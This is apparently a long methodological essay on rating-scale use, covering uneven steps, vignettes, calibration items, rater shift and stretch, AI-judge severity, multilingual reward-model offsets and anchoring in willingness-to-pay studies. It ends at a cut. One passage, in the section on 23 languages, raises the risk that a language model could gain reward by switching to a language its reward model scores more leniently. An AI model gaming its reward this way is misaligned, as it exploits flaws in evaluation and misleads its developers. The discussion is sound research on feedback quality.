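Many results can reverse if the steps between ratings are allowed to be any size, so Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how people actually space the numbers. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Respondents then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had considered the answers to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal steps.

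The researchers summarize each person's spacing as the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal steps, and 1 means a single step covers the whole range. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.17 after corrections, and few scored above 0.5. About 36% said they had wanted equal steps. Other methods gave similar results. When people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, the score was 0.14.

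Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear, which understates it a little. Five of the steps on a scale from 0 to 10 could be three times as large as the other five, and the non-linearity score would still be only 0.17. But some of the measured unevenness probably comes from people placing the slider carelessly. The uneven steps also fall in different places for different people, so they should partly cancel out in an average.

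To test how this affects published research, the researchers reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. For about 60% of the estimates, at least one relabeling could reverse the sign. Relabelings about as uneven as the ones people reported could reverse about 25% of the estimates, but they could reverse almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings.

Bond and Lang are therefore right about what ordered answers can prove, but their argument is much less damaging to the direction of well-supported findings than to their relative sizes. Even modestly uneven steps between ratings greatly changed the estimate of how much income would make up for being unemployed, and strength of preference is supposed to settle this kind of trade-off. Strength labels may be even worse, because the numbers from 0 to 10 suggest equal steps, while "slightly better" and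 "much better" don't.

### Giving everyone the same people to rate

The slider study examined the steps within a scale, and its main analysis assumes that everyone uses roughly the same scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed comparing people's scales with vignettes, which are fixed descriptions that everyone rates. The blog post *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives two vignettes about difficulty moving around, taken from a health survey. Mary has no problems walking or running and jogs 4 kilometers twice a week. Paul is an athlete who runs 20 kilometers twice a week and plays soccer.

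Suppose Ana and Ben rate themselves, Mary and Paul from 1 (extreme difficulty) to 5 (no difficulty).

| Respondent | Own mobility | Mary | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Ana and Ben both give themselves a 4, but Ana places herself between Mary and Paul, while Ben places himself below Mary. If they understand the descriptions in the same way, Ana is more mobile. The correction doesn't show how much more mobile she is, and adding vignettes would only narrow down each person's place in the order.

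The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that a person uses the categories the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. Ben would violate it if he rated himself more strictly than he rated Mary. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the described person's mobility the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if Ben were 80 and pictured Mary as 80 too, because jogging 4 kilometers would then seem more impressive.

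The economist Angus Deaton doubts that different people reading the same vignette are rating the same thing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he objects that people differ in empathy, may be unable to imagine a life unlike their own, and may fill in missing details from their own circumstances. He points out that one way to test response consistency is to check whether people whose situation matches a vignette give themselves and the person in it the same rating.

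### Measuring scale use with calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with calibration questions that have little to do with the respondent's life and should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a gray circle is, how curvy a line is and how large a region of an imaginary continent is. Nine were vignettes about fairly concrete subjects, such as memory. Respondents answered these questions, and 33 about their own well-being, on a slider from 0 to 100.

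In 2022, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 had answered the main demographic questions and passed the quality checks. Kaiser reviewed the work for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, and called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

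In the model, person $i$ gives question $q$ the rating

$$r_{iq} = \gamma + \alpha_i + \beta_i (w_q - \gamma) + \text{noise}$$

where $w_q$ is the average rating that everyone would give to the same thing, $\alpha_i$ is the person's shift and $\beta_i$ is their stretch. The constant $\gamma$, about 60 in these data, is the point around which people stretch their answers.

Estimating a person's shift and stretch takes three steps:

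1. Average everyone's ratings of each calibration question to estimate $w_q$.
2. Fit a straight line through the person's 18 ratings, plotted against those averages. Its slope is the person's stretch.
3. Compare the line's height at $\gamma$ with $\gamma$ itself. The difference is the person's shift.

The differences between people were large. The standard deviation of the shifts was 7.9 points. About 95% of stretches were between 0.4 and 1.6, so two things that a typical respondent rates 20 points apart would be 8 points apart for someone at the low end of that range and 32 for someone at the high end. Demographics such as age, income and education explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch, so adjusting for them would leave most of the variation.

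Even with 18 questions, the estimates of each person's stretch are too noisy to use for correcting that person's ratings. Their standard error averaged 0.27, while their standard deviation across people was 0.38. If someone's stretch were wrongly estimated as close to zero, dividing their answers by it would produce absurd values. The researchers therefore correct statistics for the whole sample, such as averages and correlations.

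The calibration questions seem to pick up a general habit in how people use rating scales. People who gave higher ratings to the circles, lines and regions also tended to report higher well-being, and people who spread those visual ratings more widely tended to spread their well-being ratings more widely too. Both correlations were only 0.12. With the vignettes, they were 0.39 and 0.46. Vignettes could capture scale use better, or people could have rated their own lives instead of the description. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling respondents to imagine that everything else in their life was unchanged. But the correlations were nearly identical in a follow-up survey that asked about other people's lives, so the instruction probably didn't cause the higher correlations. People may still project their own circumstances without being asked.

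As a check, respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and separately gave it in feet and inches. If the ratings tracked real height perfectly, the coefficient linking the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before adjustment and 0.85 afterward. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of this improvement occurs because the adjusted analysis divides by a standard deviation that excludes estimated response noise. This smaller divisor raises the coefficient even if the corrections for shift and stretch do nothing.

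The adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. Different groups used the scale similarly near 70, the average for life satisfaction, and less similarly near 55, the average for the anxiety question. The adjustment also cut the estimated variance of well-being by more than half, though about four fifths of that reduction came from removing noise and the rest from correcting for differences in scale use.

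Estimates of how a person uses a rating scale carry over only partly to later ratings and other topics. When 2,472 respondents answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variance in stretch persisted, but only 55% of the variance in shift did. Only about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all topics, so even a perfect measure of how someone uses the scale for gray circles would not fully capture how they use it for their happiness or a chatbot's answers.

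## Which differences in scale use distort feedback on AI responses?

Suppose two people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and agree on the quality $u$ of each response. Rater A reports $u$, while rater B reports $2u - 1$. A response worth 2 gets a 2 from A and a 3 from B, and a response worth 3 gets a 3 from A and a 5 from B. A score of 3 from A therefore indicates a better response than a score of 3 from B.

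### What survives in each format

Ratings of single responses include all of this difference between raters. If A gives a 4 to a response worth 4, and B gives a 5 to a response worth 3, the worse response gets the higher score. A reward model trained to predict these ratings would learn to rank the worse response higher.

If the same person rates both responses, the gap between the ratings removes the shift but keeps the stretch, as with the hotel ratings earlier. For responses worth 2 and 3, A's gap is 1 and B's is 2. If a developer uses these gaps as strength labels, scaled loss gives B's comparison twice the weight of A's, and margin loss gives it twice the margin, even though B doesn't care more than A about the difference between the responses.

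Asking for a strength label directly has the same problem, because B may call a difference "better" when A calls it "slightly better". The closest equivalent to a shift in this format is a habit of favoring the response on one side of the screen, and this cancels on average if the developer randomizes the order.

If the developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, this difference in scale use has almost no effect, because doubling every score and subtracting 1 leaves the order unchanged. The exception is when it creates ties. B already gives the top score of 5 to a response worth 3, so a response worth 4 also gets a 5, and B's ratings show a tie where A's show a winner. If the developer discards ties, B's preferences among the best responses are lost.

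| Feedback | Shift | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single responses | Remains | Remains |
| Gap between one person's two ratings | Cancels, except at the ends of the scale | Remains |
| Strength label | Appears only as a habit of favoring one side | Remains |
| Winner only | Cancels, apart from ties | Cancels, apart from ties |

### When more raters help

Averaging A's and B's ratings gives $1.5u - 0.5$, which is harmless as long as both judge every response and agree. When they disagree, B has more influence because B's ratings are stretched.

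With more raters, one person's habits matter less. Nobody knows how much shifts vary among people who rate AI responses. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, they had a standard deviation of 7.9 points out of 100. If they vary as much among people who rate AI responses, and a developer assigns raters to responses at random, shifts alone would typically put the average of three raters' scores off by 4.6 points. With 25 raters, the typical error from shifts would fall to 1.6 points.

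Raters often can't be assigned to responses at random, because responses in Hindi go to people who read Hindi and medical answers go to people with medical training. If the raters in such a group use the scale in the same biased way, adding more of them makes the average more precise but no less biased. HelpSteer3 may be an example, since strength labels from its different annotation companies clustered at different points on the scale.

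*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found a clearer case in one of the four datasets of offensive or hateful text ratings it analyzed. Texts with many misspellings, slang words and non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on those labels could learn that misspelled text is harmless.

Maurer and colleagues also gave every rater a separate baseline, which works like a personal shift. They didn't estimate a personal stretch because the models would have become too large to fit. With these baselines included, no demographic characteristic, such as age or gender, had a clear effect of its own in two of the four datasets. This suggests that baselines differ mostly between individuals, and averaging can reduce such differences. But the method shrinks small effects toward zero, so it could have missed modest group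 differences. Groups also reacted differently to particular texts, which subtracting a baseline doesn't correct. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings of offensiveness more than younger people's.

### A hidden slider and 25 opinions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the largest public collection of slider ratings from a wide range of people, with 68,371 scores from 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, read answers from up to four models and moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. Most people used a wide part of the scale for these first answers, but scores clustered at 1, 50 and 100. Many of the 50s probably came from people who never moved the slider.

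Only the person who wrote the prompt rated the answers to it, so a low average could come from a strict rater, difficult prompts or bad answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are less comparable between people than rankings would be. To rank the models, they counted which answer scored higher within each conversation, with a 5-point threshold for ties. This removes the effect of some people giving higher scores overall, and most of the effect of some people spreading their scores more widely, although those who do will pass the threshold more often.

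Some of the disagreement in these data can't come from scale use. In the American sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's favorite only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random. Shifting or stretching a person's ratings doesn't change which of four answers they rate highest. But participants wrote different prompts, so the 45% figure isn't a pure measure of taste.

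In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by having 25 people judge every item. They collected 18,750 ratings from 1 to 5 for 750 responses, and 12,500 strong or weak preferences for 500 pairs of responses. The 50 prompts were open-ended, and people disagreed widely. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same label and rises as the answers spread out.

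Entropy does not distinguish differences in taste from differences in scale use. Suppose 13 people strongly prefer a response and 12 weakly prefer the same one. The entropy of their ratings is the same as if 13 people preferred one response and 12 preferred the other, although in the first case the 25 people may disagree only about what "strong" means.

The study also used a second measure for pairs, which merges strong and weak preferences and so removes most of the effect of stretch. Reward models and AI judges still matched the average human preference less well on contested pairs, so stretch can't fully explain the drop. Part of it may be statistical, since average preferences on contested pairs lie close together, which lowers the correlation even if the models are no worse at judging those pairs.

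### Dividing by each rater's spread

The usual repair is to standardize each rater's scores, the simplest of the survey remedies:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

If A and B agree that three responses are worth 1, 2 and 3, A might score them 1, 2 and 3 while B scores them 1, 3 and 5. Standardizing each rater's scores turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which recovers their agreement exactly. This would work almost as well if A and B each rated a large random sample from the same pool of responses.

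Suppose two other people, C and D, use a scale from 0 to 100 in the same way but see different material. C judges answers that differ only in small wording mistakes, and D judges medical answers that range from dangerous to excellent.

| Rater | Ratings | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| C, wording slips | 88, 90, 92 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| D, medical answers | 10, 50, 90 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

C and D each gave one answer a 90, but C's 90 becomes 0 and D's becomes 1.22. A 2-point difference in wording now counts as much as a 40-point difference in medical quality. Nothing was wrong with the original ratings, and the correction removed the information a developer would need to compare the two improvements. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread would keep the sizes of the differences, but it would still make C's average answer look as good as D's.

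In the PRISM data, the spread of a person's scores depends on what they are judging. After the first round, each participant continued with their favorite model and rated two of its answers at every turn. Scores rose and covered a narrower range, as expected when the answers resemble each other and come from a model the person likes. Someone who held long conversations would therefore tend to have a higher average and a smaller spread than someone who stopped early, even if both used the slider in the same way. Kirk and colleagues compare standardizing over all of a person's scores with standardizing over the first round only. Using only the first round avoids the effect of conversation length, but scores may still differ because people chose different topics.

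### Estimating strictness from shared items

A hierarchical model estimates everyone's habits together and treats the raters as a sample from a larger population. If someone has given only a few ratings, their estimated shift stays close to the population average. For a simple shift, the model accepts this fraction of a person's apparent strictness or leniency:

$$\frac{n s^2}{n s^2 + e^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings the person gave, $s$ is the standard deviation of true shifts between people, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. Suppose $s$ is 8 points and $e$ is 20. Someone whose 5 ratings average 10 points above other people's for the same responses gets an estimated shift of 4.4 points. With 50 ratings and the same average difference, the estimate would be 8.9 points. Ordinal versions apply the same idea to a latent judgment and the cutpoints between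 categories.

Unlike standardization, this protects against overreacting to a few ratings. But a hierarchical model still can't distinguish a strict D from a D who saw worse answers unless the responses D rated overlap with those other people rated, directly or through a chain of other raters. Developers can create that overlap with calibration items, a small set of responses that every rater judges. These should probably resemble the real task, since scale use carries over only partly between topics, and raters need to mostly agree on their quality. If people have different tastes in poetry, using a poem as a calibration item would make those differences look like differences in scale use.

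In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a model of this family to AI raters of hate speech. Their many-facet Rasch model describes the choice between two neighboring categories, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

In this formula, $p_k$ is the probability of choosing category $k$, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how demanding the question is, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for category $k$. A comment has to be more hateful before a severe rater will call it hateful. If the other terms add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 chooses the higher of the two categories 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 does so half the time. Severity is therefore a shift, and this version of the model has no personal stretch because all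 raters share the same thresholds.

Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, as calibration items. They fixed the values for the comments and questions at those estimated from human ratings, then estimated each AI model's severity. The models differed systematically from people. Among 33 of them, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

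A rater should need stronger grounds to choose "strongly agree" than "agree", but the AI models' thresholds were out of order for questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Agreement statistics had missed this fault because raters who all misuse a scale in the same way can still agree with each other. Nine AI models, for example, agreed closely on the violence question.

AI judges can differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined scores for 977 essays in the style of Brazil's national exam and found a gap of 219 points between the most and least severe judges, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. The judges' order from lenient to severe was the same whether they were compared with human scores or with their own average. If a developer split essays between two of these judges, differences in the scores would mostly reflect which judge graded each essay.

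A single severity estimate for each rater may be too simple, though. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared human and automated scoring of teachers' written answers. On the task that needed more interpretation, the human raters' severity varied considerably between classroom scenarios, so a correction estimated on one scenario could be wrong for the next.

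### When people don't share one scale

All these corrections assume that raters rate responses on the same underlying dimension. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) question this for judgments of harm in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. They grouped raters by ethnicity, age and gender, and studied how they rated AI-generated images on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained experts had separately marked the same images as safe or unsafe.

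The study looked at whether each group gave unsafe images higher scores overall, and whether the share of images that experts had called unsafe rose with each step up the scale. Latinx and East Asian groups did about as well as others on the first measure but worst on the second. For East Asian raters, that share didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Shifting or stretching the scores can't correct this, because both keep 1, 2 and 3 equally spaced.

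The result depends on the standard of comparison. When the researchers used the other crowd raters' judgments as the standard instead of the experts', groups of Black raters matched it least well. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the majority may not recognize some harms that a historically marginalized group does. A model with one common scale would treat that difference as error and could remove it. Their measures can't explain why groups differ, so they don't separate perception from scale use either. Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the images behind a difference before deciding how to use the ratings.

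### Changing the numbers on the scale

An AI judge can also use two versions of a scale differently. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), five AI models rated the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of 11,700 texts using 16 scales. The scales differed in whether they allowed decimals, how many points they had and whether they included negative numbers. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature.

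Changing one feature moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average, and moved about 20% of texts into a different category when the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high thirds. Rounding causes part of this. A three-point scale without decimals can yield only 0, 0.5 or 1, so a text that scores 0.3 on a finer scale has to move. But switching between whole numbers and decimals changed the category of 18% to 20% of texts even on longer scales, where rounding matters much less.

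Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to the choice of scale, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Unlike sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, toxicity runs from none to a lot. On a scale from −5 to 5, the AI models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it is the middle of the scale. A moderately toxic comment could then get a 2, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls in the top third. Detailed rubrics hardly reduced the sensitivity, which suggests the problem lies in turning a judgment into a number.

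People show a similar effect. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to 5 than when it was numbered from 0 to 10, even though the words at the ends were the same. Developers who merge datasets with different scales therefore can't rely on converting the numbers to a common range.

### The same answer in 23 languages

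One group of raters can score consistently higher or lower than another. A restaurant with 3.5 stars on the Japanese site Tabelog can be excellent, while one with 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States can be ordinary. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), Zhou, Resck and colleagues use this comparison to introduce a similar pattern in AI evaluators. They gave four AI judges and four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations.

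Average scores from the AI judges differed between languages by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored among the highest, and Italian and French among the lowest. Reward models showed a similar pattern, with English scoring lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. The evaluators also tended to give higher scores in languages where they were less certain, but uncertainty didn't explain the whole difference.

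Checking only which of two responses scores higher can miss this offset, because the offset cancels when both responses are in the same language. On safety prompts, one reward model picked the better response 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with one cutoff score for all languages, the model accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones. For a question based on the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, the model gave the better answer, which challenged the premise, a higher score in both languages. The worse answer still scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cutoff only in Ukrainian.

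If a developer uses the scores to compare responses to the same prompt in the same language, the offset adds the same constant to every score and doesn't change which response scores highest. If the language model can choose its language, it could earn a higher reward by switching languages. Zhou and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test it.

They did test a correction, which subtracts each language's average offset from its scores. It reduced the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points, averaged across the reward models and sets of prompts. It also made the average scores identical in every language, but subtracting averages always does that. The correction was safe here because the content was the same in every language. In ordinary use, Hindi speakers might ask easier questions or get worse answers, and subtracting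 the Hindi average would hide this, just as standardizing hid the difference between C's and D's material.

Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in how widely scores spread. Scores in English had a standard deviation of 5.92, about a quarter more than the 4.69 in Persian, so the same real difference between responses would tend to affect training more in English. Another 18.8% of the variation in the corrected scores came from particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages, which can't be fixed by shifting or rescaling all of a language's scores together.

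The correction also requires knowing which language a text is in. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, and a standard language detector labeled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. The reward model scores English lower than Hindi, so the English cutoff was lower too. Half of the purely Hindi responses passed the Hindi cutoff, but 75% of the mislabeled ones passed the English cutoff.

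## How far do irrelevant numbers move stated values?

Shift and stretch are habits that people bring to a survey, but anchoring can begin during the survey, when someone's answer moves toward a number they have just seen. In the classic demonstration from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People who saw higher numbers then gave higher estimates, although they had watched the wheel spin. Few people know that percentage, so they had little else to go on, but people might be much surer of what a box of chocolates is worth to them.

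### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this with 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each one, they first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, a government identification number. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided which of these answers would determine an actual sale.

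The table shows the average WTP of students whose two digits were in the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of the class.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
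| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the overall level of a person's values is arbitrary but the differences between them are orderly.

"Coherent Arbitrariness" (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) suggests that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 acceptable for an average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the average wine, this person might say yes or no. If they say yes, then to be consistent they must value the average wine at $25 or more and the rare one more highly still. An observer who saw only the later answers would think they came from settled preferences.

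The students could have been guessing shop prices, so the researchers next used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no shop price. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people at MIT. They asked one group to consider hearing it again for 10 cents, asked another to consider 50 cents, and asked a third neither question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, and did this three times. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the third group. The groups' average answers didn't move closer together as people gained experience with the noise.

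Competition didn't remove the effect of the irrelevant number either. In another experiment, small groups of students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Bids converged within each group, but groups that had first considered $1 earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for groups that had first considered 10 cents.

The pattern also appeared when no money was involved. People in Berkeley chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. On average, those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for up to 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds.

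### How well has the result held up?

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried a similar procedure in a Los Angeles laboratory. Each student pressed a key to generate a random number from 0 to 99 and considered buying each of six products at that price. Among the 78 students in the analysis, those with numbers in the lowest fifth of the range would pay $30.70 for a cordless keyboard, and those with numbers in the highest fifth would pay $28.31. The correlation between the number and the stated value was close to zero for all six products. When 79 other students named selling prices, the correlation was significant for only one product. Anchors had no effect on the value of lotteries.

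*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent anchor raised the average payment from 19.6 to 25.2 cents, a 29% increase, compared with 50% in the original. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared without the original study's rule of counting any answer above $1 as $1.01. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, called this a misdiagnosed failure to replicate because the results were "entirely consistent with the original". Maniadis and colleagues accept that the two studies' margins of error probably overlap. With about 40 people per group, their experiment was too small to distinguish an effect half the size of the original from no effect.

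Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested whether differences in procedure could explain the conflict. In their first experiment, with 116 students, it made no significant difference whether students used their social security number or drew a card from a numbered deck, or whether they took part in class or in a laboratory. An extra dollar in the anchor raised WTP by 19 cents on average, and by 23 and 26 cents in two further experiments. In the first experiment, students with the highest numbers would pay 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those with the lowest, so the effect was clear but much smaller than in 2003.

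Yoon and colleagues found that anchors matter less when most of them lie outside the range of plausible prices. About nine in ten students valued the chocolates below $25, for example, so prices of $25 and $75 both looked far too high to them. This problem was worse in the Los Angeles experiment than in the others, but it explains only part of the difference.

In an Amsterdam experiment, 316 students each rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would take. An extra euro in the rolled price raised the stated price by only about 2 cents, with a 95% interval from −10 to 14 cents. All three estimates by Yoon and colleagues lie above that interval. The range of rolled prices can't explain the null result, because the wine had cost the researchers €6.00 or €7.50 and the dice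 covered the plausible range.

One explanation is that people follow only numbers they take to be informative. Participants in Amsterdam could see that the dice had nothing to do with wine, but Yoon and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which 34% of participants in one experiment and 15% in another considered their social security numbers informative. A comparison published with the Amsterdam results supports this explanation. Anchoring never affected valuations in experiments with clearly uninformative numbers, though there are only a few such experiments. The comparison also classed the cards Yoon and colleagues used as possibly informative, because the instructions didn't rule out a link with the real price. A card from a shuffled deck looks about as random as a die, so the explanation remains uncertain.

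The pooled evidence suggests a moderate effect that depends on how relevant the number seems. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the stated value, so the anchor would account for about 7% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.21 for explicitly random numbers, 0.28 for fixed numbers given without explanation, and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the product. The true average may be lower, because small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature, though a formal test for this gap was not significant.

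*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, covers 2,601 effects on many kinds of judgments. On average, people who saw a high anchor answered 0.83 standard deviations above people who saw a low one. (A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to roughly 0.55 on that measure.) The average effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias. Anchors had a smaller effect or none when they were random, when people merely happened to see them, or when they came from a different dimension than the one being judged.

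The two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about incentives. The broader one found smaller effects when people had something at stake, while Li and colleagues found no clear influence once they accounted for other differences between studies. Comparing existing studies is weak evidence on this question, because studies with incentives also differ in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes an experiment with 1,968 people that varied incentives and other features directly. Incentives and a page break between the anchor and the question each had little or no effect. Less relevant anchors had weaker effects, as in both meta-analyses.

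The threefold differences reported in 2003 therefore look unusual, and a number that people recognize as meaningless may not move their stated values at all. But surveys rarely show people meaningless numbers. A proposed tax looks like a hint about what a program is worth, so the larger correlations for relevant numbers are probably the better guide to how much the numbers in surveys affect answers.

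### Do relative values survive?

An anchor that shifted all of a person's values by the same amount would leave the differences between them unchanged, but one that stretched them all by the same factor would change those differences. The next table shows how much more people would pay for the better product in each pair of similar products, in dollars and as a ratio, in the original experiment and the first two experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

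| Pair | Difference, lowest fifth | Difference, highest fifth | Ratio, lowest fifth | Ratio, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and trackball, original | $7.45 | $29.46 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare and average wine, original | $3.09 | $9.64 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Keyboard and mouse, replication 1 | $16.66 | $18.57 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Fancy and normal dinner, replication 1 | $7.56 | $15.83 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
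| Keyboard and mouse, replication 2 | $10.47 | $30.50 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fancy and normal dinner, replication 2 | $5.05 | $8.44 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In five of the six pairs, the dollar difference was at least two thirds larger among people with high anchors, while the ratio changed by less than 15% in five. The groups were small, at roughly 11 to 25 people each, but the anchor seems to multiply values more than it adds a fixed amount to them. A reward model trained on the dollar differences would treat the students with high numbers as if they cared roughly four times as much about getting the keyboard instead of the trackball. Dividing each person's answers by their own average would remove most of this effect, but it carries the same risk as standardizing ratings.

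In the first noise experiment, the ratios between prices for different lengths of noise didn't depend on the anchor either. In the auctions, however, the average bid for 60 seconds was 2.8 times the bid for 10 seconds after the low anchor and 4.5 times after the high one.

The ratios between a person's stated values can be preserved only if the same number precedes all of their answers. In the third experiment by Yoon and colleagues, students drew a separate card for each product, and a higher number on the card raised the value they stated for that product. At 26 cents per dollar on the card, someone who values two products equally would state values about $8 apart if one product followed a $5 card and the other a $36 card.

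Irrelevant numbers affect the order of stated values less than the values themselves, at least between similar things. Across different kinds of product, the order of the 2003 averages sometimes changed. Students with the lowest numbers valued the design book slightly above the rare wine, while those with the highest numbers valued the wine well above the book. With about 11 students in each group, this could be chance.

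A better test is a noise experiment in which 90 students used the first three digits of their social security number as an anchor. Students with numbers above the median asked for an average of $5.76 to listen to the noise, and those below asked for $3.55. The students then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. It seems to have changed the price people put on the noise without changing how bad they thought it was.

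Even the direction of a preference isn't always fixed, though. Three later studies in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, found that people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

### Anchors that surveys supply

The order of questions in a survey can alone create an anchor. The 90 students also priced three lengths of noise, half from shortest to longest and half from longest to shortest.

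| Length of noise | Average price if asked first | Average price if asked last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

In their first answers, students asked for only 37% more to hear a noise six times as long. But students who started with the long noise asked for 2.6 times as much for it as for the short one. Ariely and colleagues see the same pattern in scope insensitivity. People who value only one amount have to pick a level more or less arbitrarily, while people who value several can adjust from their first answer. On this account, a between-subject scope test understates how much people care about size, but a within-subject test isn't clearly right either, because later answers depend on the first.

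The first number people consider can also keep affecting their answers after they have considered others. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own proposed payment. For half of them the payments were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for the rest the order was reversed. For the third noise, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just considered the higher number. An opening bid in a survey could therefore affect the values people state for later goods.

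Yes/no questions about willingness to pay include a price. In 1998, Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden asked people whether they would pay a given amount for public goods, such as saving 50,000 seabirds from oil spills, and then asked for the most they would pay. Higher opening amounts led to significantly higher answers. Li and colleagues put the correlation above 0.8, by far the largest in their collection, and treat it as an outlier.

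A simple model shows where this would do damage. Suppose a person's true value is $v$, the survey proposes a price $B$, and the person's value moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward it:

$$v' = (1-\gamma)v + \gamma B$$

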